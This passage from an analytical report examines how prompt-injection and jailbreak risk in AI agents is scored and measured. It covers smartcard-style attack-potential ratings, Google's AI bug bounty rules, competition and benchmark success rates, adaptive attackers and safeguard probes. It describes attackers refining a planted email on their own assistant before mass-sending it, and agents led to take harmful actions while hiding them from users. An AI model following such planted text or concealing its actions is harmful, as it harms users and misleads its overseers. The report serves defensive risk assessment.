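The first person to carry out an attack usually does most of the work. For smartcards, assessors therefore score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) cites the publication of a script on the internet as a reason for the distinction. If someone published a print-ready file of a sign design that worked on the car in the example above, the next attacker would need about as much skill as the person with the bag, and the score for repeating the attack would fall from 18 to about 1.

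Automation can have the same effect before anyone publishes a design. Common Criteria notes that free tools let unskilled people carry out attacks that once took expertise. If an AI agent did the design work in a week for a layman, the sign attack would lose 6 points for time and 6 for expertise. Its total would drop to 6, which is in the lowest level, though the attacker would still need a car to test it on. This is a projection for road signs, because the agents that devised new attack methods in the fourth section worked on language models in a laboratory. Attacks through text required little skill even without automation.

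Scores can also become too high. Some of the published exploits in the previous section rarely worked when researchers rebuilt them with newer models. A rating of an AI product therefore needs a date and the model version, and the assessor should repeat the rating after an update or the release of a new attack tool.

Even an up-to-date score may not reflect the number of victims. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes that assessors developed their tables for smartcards, which an attacker usually has to work on one at a time. It says that connected devices get more frequent updates, but that an attack that scales across them would be "catastrophic". The five factors don't measure the difference between an altered sign, which affects one junction, and a planted email, which can be sent to a thousand more recipients at almost no extra cost. GlobalPlatform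 also finds that the tables largely leave out attacks in several parts, such as the one on Cline in the previous section.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Google pays outsiders to report flaws that qualify under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. The rules separate security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from "abuse risks", which often come with a useful feature. Under the rules, Google should often keep such a feature and protect it against large-scale misuse.

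Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why jailbreaks don't earn rewards. They usually affect only the user's own session, so it's hard to say whom they harm. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, and it's hard to tell whether two are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online.

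Indirect injections can qualify for a bug bounty because they let one person act against another. According to Particle News, an injection that unlocks someone's smart lock is an example of a valid report under the AI reward programme that Google launched in 2025. Google pays a basic reward of up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that make a main product take a harmful action, and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data. Exceptional reports can earn $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products under its earlier rules.

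These rules determine what Google pays for, and they exclude some attacks that can cause harm. The extortionist and the weapons developers in the seventh section used models through their own sessions, so a prompt that helped them would probably have earned no reward. A count of rewarded reports will therefore include many more injections than jailbreaks, even if criminals use jailbreaks more often.

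## What do success rates in tests say about real risk?

An assessor scoring the feasibility of an unreliable attack needs to know how often it works. That figure usually comes from a test, but the same test can produce several very different success rates, and none of them measures the chance that a particular user will be harmed.

### One competition, several rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless job, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and let the participant write one piece of the text the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this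 from the user.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Across all the models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.5 rises from 0.5% to 35% when counted by scenario, because participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

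The definition of success matters as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the competition's criteria for hiding the attack. A user whose agent sent money to a stranger would count all 16% as successful attacks, although a reply that mentions the payment gives them a chance to stop it.

The average also mixes attackers of very different skill. A few people produced a large share of the successes, and one participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that faces someone like that should expect a higher rate than the average. The rate might be lower if the company faces only the crude instructions already on the web, which models followed in at most 3.9% of runs in the study by Khodayari and colleagues.

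Participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text. The bound holds only if attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the participants.

### What happens after many tries

As with the repeated jailbreak prompts in the third section, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each try. If p is 0.5%, 100 tries give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and 139 tries give about an even chance.

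Real results seldom match the formula as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a different Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time (the formula predicts 38%) and 100 attempts 63% of the time (the formula predicts 99%). According to VentureBeat, when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, compared with the formula's prediction of almost 100%.

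The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 0.5%, but 100 tries succeed in only 32% of scenarios, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the hard half. In the extreme case, the attack always works in one scenario in 200 and never in the others, so the success rate stays at 0.5% however often the attacker tries. Whenever the odds differ between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates how often blind repetition succeeds.

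An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails had a starting success rate of 0.67%, at which 45 independent tries would succeed in about 26% of scenarios. Their attacking model reached 96.7% with up to 45 rewrites. Detection has the opposite effect because it can cut off further tries, for example if the provider suspends the attacker's account after the third.

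### One email and a thousand inboxes

An attacker with many possible victims doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on how it tested the model), Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.5%, that email would deceive five AI assistants on average. If the assistants all run on the same model, they may tend to fail or resist together, so one email might deceive none of them and another might deceive hundreds, though the average would still be five.

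The success rate in a test can also greatly underestimate the risk from this kind of attack, because it counts the failed attempts made before finding an email that works. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and the attacks worked at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who needs 200 attempts to find an email that works can make them on their own assistant, then send only that email to other people.

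Other steps reduce the number of victims. Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 emails, one recipient in ten lets an assistant read their mail, and one in five of those gives it a task that leads it to the planted text. Then 200 assistants read the planted text. The attack would deceive one of them at a success rate of 0.5%, and 100 at a rate of 50%. The true number would probably be between these, because other people's inboxes and instructions differ from the ones the attacker practised on.

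### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A defence can do very well against an attack that its developers already know. In July 2026, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and a user who fails with it can try another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents that adaptive attackers, who change their methods to suit the defence, have defeated many published defences.

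Anthropic's September card includes both kinds of test. For the first, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. For the second, it trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Adaptive attacker: successful attempts | Adaptive attacker: scenarios won |
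|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resists the fixed attacks much better than Opus 5 but does worse against the adaptive attacker. The fixed-attack test covers more kinds of work, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because even in its coding scenarios the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 tries. Sonnet 5 did best against the adaptive attacker, which beat it in only seven scenarios.

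The attacker in the second test had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know the target's set-up and would risk discovery with each attempt. But Gray Swan had trained the test's attacker against earlier Claude models and did not retrain it for the new ones, so a criminal who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so these figures describe the previous version.

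### Testing the product

The coding results above are for models without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the adaptive attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts. The number of scenarios in which it succeeded fell only 42%, from 31 to 18. For an attacker who can make 200 attempts, the number of scenarios is the more relevant measure.

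Some safeguards add little protection. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company therefore can't assume that adding a filter makes a product much safer than the model alone.

It can also be unclear which model a test has measured. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible cyber or biological danger, they can pass a request for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs in the fixed-attack test. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled, so the switch made no visible difference to the result. But Fable 5.1's excellent score is based on only five successful attacks, and two or three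 more would have changed it noticeably.

A success rate also doesn't show how many false alarms a defence raises. Akinrele and Gowda observe that harmless messages often make up most real traffic, so even a modest false alarm rate can make a filter unusable. Khodayari and colleagues found a planted instruction on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page that had one.

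### Who decides that an attack worked

The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026, does not test adaptive attacks. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy, to each of eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones, so the jailbreaks account for only part of the second figure.

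The average combines techniques with very different success rates. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. The rate was 12.0% to 14.9% for coded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording, so an attacker who has read the research would start with role-play.

Language models judged the answers. On a separate set of answers that humans also judged, the models passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report 37.9% as unsafe, but the benchmark's reported rate was 18.65%. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Either way, the measured errors can't be used to correct the 18.65%, and Maple and colleagues warn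 against treating their rates as precise.

They also failed to reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers on these jailbreaks, partly because those papers define success differently.

Success was easier to judge in the competition, because in 39 of its 41 scenarios ordinary code could check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. But in 34 scenarios, a language model also had to judge the agent's reply.

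### Why image results are easier to compare

Maple and colleagues trace the attack success rate to research on image classifiers, where the fixed budget and checkable labels suit it better. An image counts as a failure if any attack in the test works on it, so the measure already reflects the number of tries. The closest equivalent in the injection competition is the 35% of scenarios in which at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded, rather than the 0.5% of attempts that succeeded.

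Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be compared across years because the images, the perturbation budget and the main set of attacks stay the same, so 75% this year is better than 70% last year. Tests of language models have no such fixed task, and one model can have many attack success rates, as Opus 4.5 does.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
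| Selected attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan test with stronger attacks, one try | 4.7% |
| The same test, 100 tries | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| The same test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

None of these figures contradicts another, but a company could advertise the first and a critic could quote the fourth.

Comparisons are safest between models that faced the same attackers, scenarios and judges at about the same time. In the competition, roughly equal numbers of people attacked most of the models, so the gap between 0.5% and 8.5% probably reflects a real difference. Comparing one model with and without a safeguard in the same test is also reasonable.

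Even a shared benchmark can be unfair. Models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark built from those attacks, because participants tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison. It reports that attacks on the best remaining rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. Gray Swan tested rivals through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, while the Claude models had some of theirs switched off.

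Comparisons between years are much weaker because the tests change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September its rate was 4.8%, but by then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require outside tests to use its blocking classifiers. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in an early version of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.57 points in the 2026 version, but the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

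The lower success rates in the later competition are not clear evidence of progress. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time in an earlier competition, compared with 0.5% to 8.5% in the later one. It gives an overall rate of 12.7% for all types of attack. But participants succeeded in about 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, so the published rates evidently use a smaller denominator. The later competition's overall rate, counted by attempts, was 3.2%. The similarity of these two rates doesn't show a lack of progress either, since the earlier competition included direct attacks and the later one required the agent to hide what it had done.

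Even when every attack fails in testing, some may succeed in real use. The same Decoder article reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because nobody has a list of future attacks to draw from.

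### Measuring the time it takes

Attacks take time and money, so a useful measure is how long a skilled person needs to defeat a product's safeguards. At a success rate of 0.5%, a success takes 200 attempts on average. If writing each attack and reading the reply takes three minutes, the attacker needs about ten hours. The Common Criteria table in the previous section assigns zero points for elapsed time to anything up to a day, so this attack gets the same score on that factor as one that always works.

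Expert time also has weaknesses as a measure. It depends on who the experts are, and times may vary widely within a small group. If the experts give up after 40 hours, that figure is only a minimum for the time needed. Expert time also depends on the goal, since one forbidden answer is usually easier to get than a method that works on nearly every forbidden request. Like the feasibility scores in the previous section, it falls sharply once somebody publishes a working method, at least until the developer blocks that method.

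### Do falling rates mean less risk?

The expected loss from prompt injection in a given period is roughly

N × a × p × h

where N is the number of tasks that people give to agents, a is the share of those tasks in which the agent meets an attack, p is the attack success rate and h is the average loss from a success. Tests of models measure only p.

On the original version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the same improvement held in practice and nothing else changed, losses would fall by nearly two-thirds. But if people also gave agents three times as many tasks, successful attacks would rise by about 9%. If agents that could once only draft replies could now make payments, the average loss could grow much faster than that.

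Agents are also taking on work that inherently exposes them to attackers. The AI Now Institute studied agents that check whether outside software is safe. Such an agent has to read code that attackers may have written, and instructions in that code can make it act against its own user. These agents are much more likely to encounter an attack than one that summarises a colleague's report.

The four terms influence one another. A low success rate may discourage attackers, so losses fall faster than p does. Companies may also respond to a low rate by giving agents more power and fewer human checks, which raises h and makes each success more attractive to attackers. More capable models are not necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a model did on a hard science test and how well it resisted attack, and the link could have been due to chance.

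A company can use a success rate to estimate its losses if it also knows how often it is attacked and how much a successful attack could cost. Suppose the marketplace's email assistant reads 2,000 messages a day, one message in 10,000 is an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The marketplace would face 73 attacks a year, and on average fewer than one would succeed. With refunds capped at $100, the expected loss is about $73 a year. With a cap of $5,000, it could reach $3,650. Lowering the cap from $5,000 to $100 would therefore reduce the loss more than halving the success rate would. If word spread that the marketplace paid out, and one message in 100 became an attack, the expected loss would grow a hundredfold with no change in the model's test results.
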